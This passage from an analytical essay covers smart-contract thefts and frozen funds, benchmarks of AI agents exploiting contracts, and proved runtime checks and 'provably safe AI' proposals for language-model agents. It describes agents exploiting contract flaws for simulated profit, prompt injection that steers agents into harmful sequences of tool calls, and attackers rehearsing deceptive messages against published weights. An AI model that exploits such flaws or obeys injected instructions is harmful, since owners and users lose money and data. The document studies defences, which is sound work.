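Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers wrote an update to the network's software that would reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its children. This would freeze the money without reversing anything. It was due to take effect on 30 June if enough operators voted for it. Two days before that, Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, disclosed a flaw in the update. Operators' computers had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the fund, and if it did, they discarded it without collecting a fee. An attacker could therefore have kept the whole network busy for free. Lange pointed out that operators could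 vote the update down, and that there was no hurry because nobody could retrieve the stolen ether before 14 July. That delay had given the developers time to find the mistake in their update.

On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, new software moved about 12 million ether from the thief's and the rescuers' funds into a contract from which investors could withdraw it. According to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), about 85% of miners, the operators who then added blocks to the ledger, accepted the change, and investors had already received about 4.5 million ether when he wrote. Rescuers already controlled most of the 12 million ether before the change, and the software changed the balances of those funds without undoing other people's transactions. Fortune (2016) therefore exaggerated when it called the change a full rollback that removed 12 million ether from the hackers' accounts.

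Some operators refused to accept the change and kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split then owned coins on both ledgers. A stranger could copy a payment from one ledger to the other, so a user who paid someone in ether might also lose the same number of Classic coins. In *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016), Buterin told users to use a special contract to move their Classic coins to a separate account, and to try it first with a very small amount.

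The rescue was exceptional, and Ethereum's developers didn't want contract authors to count on another. On the day of the theft, Buterin advised contract authors not to put more than about $10 million in one contract until the community had better tools or more experience with bugs. Many contracts, including Tornado Cash, have since held far more.

### Parity's frozen wallets

In 2017 the owners of several hundred Ethereum wallets lost access to their money, though no one had stolen it. The company Parity had designed the wallets to require several people's signatures for a payment. Each wallet was a small contract that relied on the same library for its main functions, including payments. Parity released this library on 20 July 2017, a day after thieves used a bug in the earlier wallets to steal more than $30 million.

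The library fixed that bug, but Parity forgot to claim ownership of the library, so anyone else could. In early August a GitHub user pointed this out. According to Parity's own account, quoted by Sophos, the company took the advice as a suggested improvement and put it off until a later regular update. On 6 November a user called devops199 became the library's owner, apparently believing it was an ordinary wallet, and then deleted it. This froze 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, worth more than $150 million at the time.

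The law firm Proskauer (2017) explains that the wallets' owners could not link them to another library. OpenZeppelin argued that an upgrade mechanism could have switched the wallets to a safe library. OpenZeppelin had an interest in this argument because it was developing such a mechanism, but the argument is sound. Parity had made the unfortunate choice of letting the library's owner delete it when nobody could replace it.

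Only the network could have restored the wallets. Under a later proposal, *EIP-999*, Ethereum's operators would have restored the library in a repaired form that nobody could claim or delete. This would have been a smaller intervention than The DAO's rescue, because it would have taken no money from anyone. But one participant in the debate compared such proposals to court cases, which set precedents, and Ethereum never adopted EIP-999. Proskauer had already reported fears that repeated rescues would split the community and weaken confidence that the ledger was permanent.

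The owners also had poor prospects in court. They had accepted a licence that offered the software "as is", without warranty. Proskauer thought they might argue that Parity had been negligent in ignoring the August warning, but they would first have had to persuade a US court that the maker of free software owed them a duty of care. Even if they had won, Parity might not have had enough money to pay them.

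Operators of smaller networks have intervened more readily. Sui's operators froze most of the money taken from Cetus, and Hydration paused its entire blockchain. These interventions can only affect assets still on the operators' own blockchain. They also make contracts on such networks less immutable than their code suggests, because depositors must consider what the operators might do as well as what the code allows.

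### Truebit and the age of a contract

Truebit, a service that checks computations done outside the blockchain, opened in April 2021. On 8 January 2026 a thief took 8,535 ether, worth $26.4 million, from it, as The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) reported. The security firm Cantina traced the theft to an arithmetic mistake in the contract that priced Truebit's tokens. The mistake had apparently been there since launch, and exploiting it cost less than $40.

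The common assumption that somebody would already have found any serious bug in an old contract is reliable only if attackers stay equally good. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each month of finding a certain flaw. The contract then has a 56% chance of surviving 57 months, roughly the time Truebit lasted. If better tools then raise the monthly chance to 10%, a contract that survived those 57 months has only a 28% chance of surviving the next year.

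Truebit's developers could have repaired the flaw, because the contracts were upgradeable. But Cantina found no public audit, so it is quite possible that no outside expert ever looked for the flaw. The ability to upgrade a contract is of little use if nobody is checking the code. Truebit had also not published the faulty contract's source code. Withholding source code used to discourage thieves, because they had to work from the bytecode, but Cantina argues that AI has made such work much easier. Cantina sells the kind of continuing security services it recommends.

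According to DL News, the security researcher Weilin Li sees Truebit as part of a trend of attacks on older contracts, along with Balancer and two services launched in 2020, Yearn's first version and Rari Capital. A handful of thefts is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic found no meaningful link between how long contracts had been running before thieves attacked them and how much its AI agents could take, which depended mainly on how much money the contracts held. But all the contracts in that comparison had been robbed, so it can't show whether older contracts are more likely to be attacked.

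### AI agents as attackers

Anthropic's December 2025 study measured how well AI agents can find and exploit flaws in contracts. Each agent had an hour to make a profit from a previously robbed contract on a private copy of a blockchain. The agents succeeded with 207 of 405 contracts, perhaps partly because the models' training data described the thefts. Three models between them also succeeded with 19 of 34 contracts that were robbed after their training data ended. These simulated thefts totaled $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

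Anthropic also tried two models on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so a thief would have made $218. Nearly all the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, so the profit depends heavily on the price of computing. At a tenth of that price, the profit would have been about $3,350.

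Discovering a flaw may help little once a contract is in use. Anthropic's researchers found no way to contact the developer of one of the contracts, and four days later a thief used the same flaw to take about $1,000. The developers of the other contract didn't reply, but an anonymous rescuer happened to find its flaw too and returned the money to its owners.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test in which agents try to find, repair or exploit about 120 serious flaws from past audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on exploitation, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33%. Agents did worse at finding flaws, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one. OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training, and that at least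 four of the supposed flaws could not be exploited.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, avoided the memory problem by using 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but when five agents each tried to exploit all 22 contracts, all 110 attempts failed. Peng and colleagues, who have ties to the security firm BlockSec, concluded that agents could filter out common mistakes but not replace human auditors.

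Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported nearly the opposite result. The researchers work at Anthropic and tested its models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for simulated takings of $35 million. One of the contracts, Truebit, probably accounts for most of that total, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited it too.

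Mythos Preview is stronger than any model Peng and colleagues had, but that explains at most part of the difference in results, because Anthropic's older agents had already exploited more than half of the contracts that were unfamiliar to them. The test conditions also differed. In the original version of Anthropic's test, an agent received the contract's source code and balances and started with a million coins, and Anthropic counted the best of eight attempts. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. A real thief can do those things for the agent, so Anthropic's conditions are probably closer to what a contract has to withstand.

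The most recent results come from the audit firm Dedaub. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* describes giving agents the code from eight of the firm's past audits without the reports. Six of the audits were of Solidity contracts, with 22 serious bugs in total. The median agent found 23% of these bugs in June 2026 and 45% about four months later. One of the newest general models, given a single prompt, did better than the elaborate systems of June.

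| Test | When | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2025 | Exploit 34 contracts robbed after training | 19 exploited by three models together |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | Exploit flaws from past audits | 71% for the best agent |
| Peng and colleagues | March 2026 | Exploit 22 recently robbed contracts | None exploited |
| Cheng and colleagues | May 2026 | Exploit 12 recently robbed contracts | All 12 exploited by the best model |
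| Mansouri | Autumn 2026 | Find 22 serious bugs in Solidity code | 45% for the median agent, 73% for all agents together |

The percentages in the table are not comparable because the tasks differ, but within each test that compared older and newer models, the newer ones did much better. Cheng and colleagues say that the amount Anthropic's models take in simulations has been doubling every 0.7 months, but this figure is unreliable when one or two contracts determine the total. More than one company's models have this ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security tests.

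Developers can use the same agents before release. In Dedaub's test, the agents found 16 serious bugs that the original human auditors had missed, and a single prompt to a leading model cost about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code. Mansouri still advises against relying on agents alone. Dedaub sells audits, but his reason is a good one. An auditor has to find every bug in one contract, while a bounty hunter needs only one bug in any contract. The same is true of a thief. Suppose a contract has three serious bugs and an agent has a 45% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The agent will find at least one of them 83% of the time, which may be enough for a thief, but all three only 9% of the time.

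Immutability makes this imbalance worse because developers can use only the tools that exist before release, while thieves can try again with every new model. A contract that Dedaub's agents checked in June might have been released with bugs that the October agents would find.

### Agents that nobody can update

A developer who publishes an AI model's weights loses control of it in the same way. A later version may be safer, but the developer can't make anyone switch to it, and copies of the old one may run for years. A model built into a device that never connects to the internet is just as hard to correct. Somebody could also write an immutable contract that accepts instructions only from an agent with a particular fingerprint. If that agent turned out to be easy to fool, nobody could change the contract to accept a different one.

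Published weights also let attackers practise. In the tests of AI agents, the models could rehearse a theft on a private copy of the blockchain until it worked, without alerting the owner of the real contract. Someone with a copy of an agent's weights and instructions can likewise privately test thousands of deceptive messages and send only the one that works. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the attacker has to practise there, where the developer may see the failed attempts and close the account.

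A message that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool others with the same weights and instructions. Anthropic's study included a flaw that affected many contracts. GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulation, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it systematically looked for other places with the same flaw. A company that sells a million identical household agents would have a similar problem, and could not send them a correction if their policies could not be changed.

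Some of the remedies for contracts would still work for agents. A bank can hold an agent's large payments for several days without changing the agent's weights, which gives the owner time to cancel a fraudulent one. But The DAO's investors recovered their ether because it sat in a known place for weeks and the network could move it back, whereas an agent that sends its owner's medical records to a stranger has made a disclosure that can't be undone. Delays help only with actions that a person can inspect before they take effect, and they make the agent less useful for anything urgent.

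Keeping the power to update an agent doesn't fully solve the problem either. Parity's library and the first software written to freeze The DAO's ether were both hurried repairs that introduced new flaws, and retraining an agent may do the same. If the developer stops looking for problems, as may have happened at Truebit, the agent's flaws will go uncorrected even though it can be updated.

Stronger attackers weaken some kinds of evidence much more than others. If expert testers spend a month trying to fool an agent and fail, their report shows only that they could not fool it with the tools they had at the time. A valid proof that a contract never creates tokens without payment still applies when attackers improve, as long as its assumptions hold. Nearly all the evidence about how an agent based on a large language model behaves comes from tests, so a certificate for an agent that cannot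 be changed would need an expiry date, even if the agent could run indefinitely.

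## Proved rules enforced around an unproved agent

Methods for proving properties of neural networks do not yet scale to today's language models, and tests of an agent become less reliable as attackers improve. Most current attempts to give agents formal guarantees therefore leave the model unproved. Instead, the developer places a runtime check between the model and its tools and proves properties of the check, which is a much smaller program than the model. Every action the model proposes must pass this check before it is carried out.

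### From a proposed action to a verdict

Suppose a household agent reads an electricity bill and decides to pay it. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "pay $80 to account 1234". Software around the model intercepts the call before it reaches the bank and collects the facts needed to apply the rules. The amount is in the call, but other facts require interpretation. If a rule allows payments to account numbers from the owner but not to those from a stranger's email, the software has to determine where 1234 came from. *ActGov* (2026) describes a check that uses a language model to label facts of this kind but never to judge whether an action is safe. Ordinary code compares the labelled facts with the rules.

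*Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents in which a check can allow a call, refer it to a person, or deny it. If the check allows the payment, the software passes the call to the bank. If the check denies it, the model usually gets a message and can propose something else.

The step that compares facts with rules is well suited to formal proof because it is short and always gives the same verdict for the same facts. The labelling step is much less suitable because a language model does it.

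### VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, had a language model write the check as well. Most of the work happens before the agent starts:

1. The user states a rule in ordinary words, for example that the agent must not email anyone outside the company.
2. A language model writes a short Python function to enforce the rule, and a list of exact conditions that the function must satisfy.
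3. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading itself.
4. The system generates tests and revises the function until it passes them.
5. Nagini, a proving tool for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises the function or the conditions and tries again.

Because of the last step, a failed proof can lead to weaker conditions instead of better code. Miculicich and colleagues accept that the user has to read the conditions and confirm that they express the original intent.

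Once the agent is running, a language model reads the agent's proposed action and fills in the values that the function needs. In an example from the system's instructions, the text is a request to email alex@example.com and a second person identified only by name, and the sample output contains an address for both. The proof covers what the function does with those addresses, but not whether the second one belongs to the right person.

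Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark of attacks that feed an agent malicious instructions or corrupt its memory. They compared it with a guardrail, a language model that reads the same information and judges directly whether the action breaks the rules. Both defences reduced the attackers' success to zero, so the difference lies in how much of its real work the agent still completed:

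| Model behind the agent | Attacks that succeed without a defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack, guardrail | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 46.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 49.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 68.4% | 85.1% |

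The guardrail figures are averages of the published results for four kinds of attack. The paper's stated averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 are lower, at 40.2% and 44.6%, and do not match its detailed results.

These numbers provide little evidence about the proof's value. When the researchers added the steps one at a time, attackers' success rate fell from 53.5% to about 10% once the model had written a function, and to zero before Nagini had proved anything. A proof's advantage is that it also covers inputs nobody tried, which a benchmark cannot contain.

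Both security and task completion depended heavily on the response to a violation. Ending the task stopped every attack but left every task unfinished. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan let it finish 62% of tasks, but 12% of attacks succeeded. Miculicich and colleagues got the best results by blocking the suspicious tool call and asking for a new plan.

On a second benchmark, about access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made the right decision every time. On a third, about which users may take which actions on websites, it was right in 95% to 97% of cases, while an unproved system called AGrail was right in 98%.

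### Translating instructions into Cedar

Companies already have written instructions for their staff and agents, often far too many to translate into code by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to translate such instructions into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. They started from 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had written exact checks by hand for only 23 of them.

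One language model writes the Cedar rules, and Cedar's own tools then reject rules that have faulty syntax, refer to things that don't exist, contradict each other or can never apply. These checks are exact, but a rule can pass them all and still mean the wrong thing, so a second language model judges whether the meaning is right.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of medical agents and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. They did not compare the rules with a correct translation or measure whether an agent could still do its job. Among runs in which the agent tried to write anything to a patient's record, the rules would have blocked between 94% and 100%, including runs on ordinary tasks with no attacker. Two rules that require the user's confirmation before any write fired 416 times each, more than any others. The agents may have broken the instructions in nearly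 all of these runs, but a faulty translation that refused every write would have blocked all of them. A high block rate is therefore weak evidence that the translation is correct.

Comments in the published rules are more informative, because they describe where the translation departs from the text:

| Written instruction | Cedar rule |
|---|---|
| Retrieve only what is needed | Refuses requests for more than 50 records |
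| Ask whether a duplicate entry is intended | Refuses every duplicate |
| Mark a request as urgent only if the user said so | At first refused urgent requests even when the user had asked for urgency; now relies on a search of the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "ASAP" |
| Summarise patient data, and do not paste whole records | None, because a rule would have to judge the agent's prose |

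Other studies of translation found errors just as hard to notice. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) lists missing prohibitions and incomplete conditions among the serious errors, but counts a translation as correct if it compiles and passes tests. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) warns that a small change in meaning can silently permit too much access.

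One remedy is to ask a language model whether the original sentence states each exact rule derived from it. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this method caught 94.6% of 650 deliberately inserted errors, such as a rule that covered a whole patient record when the sentence mentioned only one item in it. The method cannot catch the most common real error, in which the translation records a permission or duty in a form that produces no rule, because it checks only the rules that exist. Certora's proofs about Balancer likewise did not reveal that a property about prices was missing.

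### Where 38 studies run into trouble

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, surveyed 38 studies and found difficulties at every stage. They consider specification the worst bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The syntax was valid 96.1% of the time, but the meaning was right only 24.8% of the time. A model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, and a planning problem is not a safety rule, but the gap shows that valid syntax is weak evidence of correct meaning.

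Plans that are long or change along the way are hard to verify in advance. The systems in the survey that check a whole plan handle 5 to 30 actions, and many require the plan to be fixed. Most agents instead choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Runtime checks can handle long or changing plans because they check each action as it comes up.

The survey's evidence on enforcement comes largely from one experiment, reported in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). Agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop, and a verifier reviewed each action. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. They seldom recovered after the verifier refused an action. Runs with at least one refusal succeeded 21% of the time at best, and almost never on the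 harder shop tasks. The reviewing also at least doubled the text the models had to process.

This is poor evidence about proved checks. The verifier was the same small language model that proposed the actions, and after three refusals the system accepted the last proposal. Sah and colleagues also describe the 94% as a share of actions in one place and a share of runs in another.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a different design that avoided the loss. It checks a tool call while the model is still writing it and steers the model towards a call the rules permit. According to Dantas and colleagues, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%.

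Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, including those about translation and the cost of enforcement. One person selected the studies for their survey, and when three of the researchers later repeated the search, they found ten relevant studies that the survey had missed.

### Fifty payments of $99

Even a correctly translated rule can fail if it checks each action separately. If a rule caps each payment at $100 and the agent makes fifty payments of $99, every payment obeys the rule, but $4,950 leaves the account. The owner presumably wanted the cap to limit losses, and it didn't. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general problem, in which text planted in an email or web page leads an agent to make a series of tool calls that are individually ordinary but harmful together.

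The repair is to give the check a memory. Let T be the total paid so far, x the next payment and C a cap on the total. The check allows the payment only if

x ≤ 100 and T + x ≤ C

and then adds x to T. The invariant T ≤ C can be proved in the same way as an invariant of a contract. It holds at the start, when T is 0. An allowed payment makes the total T + x, which the rule has just compared with C, and a refused payment leaves T alone. No number of payments can therefore break it, provided that the check finishes with one payment before it considers the next.

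The choice of period makes a large difference:

| Rules | Agent tries to make | Payments allowed | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 per payment | 50 payments of $99 | 50 | $4,950 |
| $100 per payment, $500 per day | The same, all in one day | 5 | $495 |
| $100 per payment, $500 per day | The same, five a day for ten days | 50 | $4,950 |
| $100 per payment, $500 in total | The same, over any period | 5 | $495 |

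A daily cap only slows the loss unless somebody notices it. A lifetime cap limits the loss, but an agent whose rules nobody can change would have to stop paying bills permanently after the first $500. Either cap still allows $495 to go to a fraudster and blocks a genuine $120 electricity bill. If the household has a second agent with its own cap, the possible loss doubles.

Cedar cannot store T because it evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. Mondl and colleagues used other software to compute facts about the session and pass them to the rules. A proof about a Cedar rule would then cover the comparison with C but not the arithmetic that produced T.

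### A check with a memory

Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, includes the memory in the proof. In an example from *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent may read a company's inventory and upload status reports to an outside website, but must not upload the inventory. Tether allows the agent to upload a report. It also allows the agent to copy the inventory into the report, but from then on labels the report as sensitive. When the agent repeats the upload with exactly the same command, Tether refuses, whereas a check without a memory would have to give the same answer both times.

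Tether tests a command by running it on a disposable layer over the computer's files. It holds back any network requests and observes which files the command reads and writes. If the rules permit the reads, writes and requests, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Sistla and colleagues wrote 24 rules and proved seven invariants about them in Lean. One invariant is that data labeled "secret" never reaches an outside computer. The proofs cover every starting state and any number of actions, well beyond the single steps and short sequences that Dantas and colleagues had found a few months earlier.

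The proofs cover abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". A separate program works out which of these actions a real command has performed. The researchers tested that program with randomly generated commands but did not prove it correct. It is part of the trusted base, along with the operating system, the network software, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

In recorded runs of programming agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks of the kinds it can represent. It also stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of these the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and Sistla and colleagues consider those refusals correct. In 17 others the agent had searched a whole disk, and Tether counted every secret file opened in the search as read by the agent. If only one run in a thousand is an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack it blocks.

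The perfect score may not carry over to new tasks, because the researchers refined their rules on runs from the same benchmarks. The score also excludes attacks that no rule about how data moves can catch, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. Of the runs outside the main test that the researchers could replay, 28% in one benchmark and 22% in the other required a judgement about content.

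The properties that Sistla and colleagues proved, like the invariant about payments, show that the check obeys its rules. They don't show that the rules are right, and the Cedar translation shows how easily rules can differ from the text they came from. The proofs also assume that every action passes through the check. This assumption matters especially for an agent whose weights are public, because the check is not part of the weights and whoever runs a copy decides whether to install one. A sequence of permitted actions may also do harm that no invariant covers.

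### A certificate based on simulations

A company that wants to certify an agent before release needs evidence about the agent's judgement as well as its limits. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "Trust Certificate" for agents in banking, insurance and healthcare. A language model marks the agent's answers to simulated cases. An agent with a pass rate of 95% or more is approved, one below 80% is rejected, and a person decides on any agent in between. A digital signature ties the certificate to one version of the agent, and the certificate expires after a set time.

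Expiry and a fixed version would suit an agent that cannot be changed, but the thresholds are much weaker than a proof. An agent that fails one case in twenty can still be approved. If the simulated cases were typical of its work and it handled a thousand cases a day, it would get about fifty a day wrong.

The paper evaluates the quality of the simulated cases, not the safety of any agent. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of having a language model write the cases, checking each against a list of 125 legal requirements. Their method, which gives the model a structured description of the industry and its regulations, covered 48.3% of the list. A method based on invented customer types covered 33.1%. A plain request covered 41%, which was not significantly different statistically from the result for their method. The certificate is supposed to require 95% coverage.

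The researchers also planted 25 faults in agents to see whether the cases would expose them. Cases from their method exposed 40%, the lowest of the four, although the method did better when other models wrote the cases. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate, and the mechanism that would block uncertified agents is only a design. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The paper states that simulation gives statistical confidence but no formal guarantee.

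### The case for a narrow guarantee

Defenders of proved checks can accept most of these limits and still argue that a narrow guarantee is useful. A $500 cap holds whether the agent has misread a bill, picked up a bad habit in training or believed a fraudster. As with other proofs, stronger attackers don't weaken the guarantee if the trusted base is sound. Mondl and colleagues point out that an attacker's arguments can't change a rule engine's rules, because the engine doesn't process them.

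The usual alternative is to have a second language model review each action. Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code that works this way. Auto Mode missed 29 of the 344 attacks, and 37 when given Tether's rules in writing. Its verdict on the same run could also change between attempts. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only attacks that Tether can represent. With the written rules, Auto Mode stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%). The two make different mistakes, so a developer has good reason to use both.

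*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) adds that a check can be worthwhile even if the agent completes fewer tasks, because it prevents unsafe actions. The paper also found that small Python checks on an agent's tool calls can increase the number of completed tasks by stopping the agent from making a wrong database entry that it could not later undo.

A separate check also helps when an agent's policy is fixed, because somebody may be able to correct the check's rules after release without changing the agent's weights. The owner could raise the $500 cap, or add a rule about recipients after a fraud. As with an upgradeable contract, whoever can change the rules could also misuse that power, for example by removing the cap.

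## The dispute over provably safe AI

Proved checks such as Tether enforce narrow rules on an agent whose judgement remains unproved. Some researchers want far more, arguing that nobody should deploy a powerful AI system without a proof that its actions will be safe. One version of their proposal extends smart contracts to the physical world.

### Proof as a condition of deployment

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only sure way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They reason that even a far cleverer machine cannot do what is provably impossible. A proof is also much easier to check than to find, and one checker they mention is only 300 lines of Python, so people could accept a proof from a machine they don't trust.

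Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. People would keep control of the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the deployed code to be a neural network, because they think networks are too messy to verify. Computer chips would not run powerful programs that lacked a proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not act without one. They call the rule built into such a device a "provable contract" and describe it as a generalisation of a smart contract. Other contracts could set voting rules for changing it, as some upgradeable smart contracts already do.

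The claim that proof is the only way to ensure AI is safe relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro reason that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AGI may find a way to violate it. But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, or about 10^2,466, and the shortest proof about its behavior might be too long for any computer to write. The lack of a known proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Omohundro has also made the weaker claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. The record of smart contracts fits this weaker claim better, since several had flaws that experts missed during years of review.

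### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more flexible scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors. The scheme has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
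- **Verifier:** a procedure that establishes whether the AI meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

Bak and Tran's study of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks used a world model (a simplified description of how the aircraft fly), the rule that the aircraft never collide, and a search backwards from every possible collision. A rule against harming people also needs a world model, to work out what happens after the agent acts, but a spending cap does not, because it concerns only what the agent does.

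Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | Ordinary language that an AI interprets | Handwritten rules for a few properties that are easy to define | Everything people might want in every situation |
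| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read |

The guarantee need not be absolute. A verifier could show that the chance of harm stays below some limit, and the calculation can allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

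(1 − ε)^n

For 1,000 steps, that is only 37% if ε is 0.1%, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. The proof doesn't give the value of ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence about the world.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Too wide a range would make many true properties impossible to prove, as happens with contract provers that assume an unknown outside contract might do anything.

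Dalrymple and colleagues also want a separate program to compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two differ. A developer could authorise an AI for a limited period, and it would then shut down unless it passed verification again. The developer could build this limit into an agent that nobody can update, but anyone who obtained the agent's weights could run them without the limit unless the hardware enforced it, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

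The 2024 paper makes a weaker claim than *Provably safe systems*. It says that the approach may be necessary, that other routes to quantitative guarantees may exist, and that developers should combine it with testing and other methods.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on developing these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, for example in running power grids, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies each action is safe before allowing it.

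ARIA changed the plan because of rapid progress in AI. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI because he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools that let many AI agents write formal models and proofs together. It also dropped a planned call for further projects on physical systems. These projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to users. But a gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can obtain a similar AI without one, and ARIA concluded that it could no longer assume high-risk AI would be kept from the public.

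Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, wrote in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely". Ammann wants to start with cybersecurity and extend the work to physical systems later. As of December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. This work has a good precedent in an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

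The programme, which ends in 2027, therefore now mainly uses AI to prove things about software and hardware. If it succeeds, it will be good evidence that AI can make verified software affordable, but much weaker evidence that people can prove a general-purpose AI safe.

### The gap between the model and the world

Doubts about provably safe AI are older than these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, partly because even simplified forms of checking one's own meaning are NP-complete. As with neural networks, NP-completeness concerns the worst case and may not apply to the system somebody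 wants to verify.

Dickson (2024) makes a more practical case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars, which protected the mission from certain programming errors but not from a broken transistor or wrong assumptions about the Martian surface. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

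Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that to prove a new DNA sequence is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body at the start of the simulation. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

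Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be useful without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. For viruses, Ammann suggests rejecting a genetic sequence if any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it avoids simulating a whole body. It covers only one route to harm, though, and Dickson had already mentioned another, in which somebody inserts the sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

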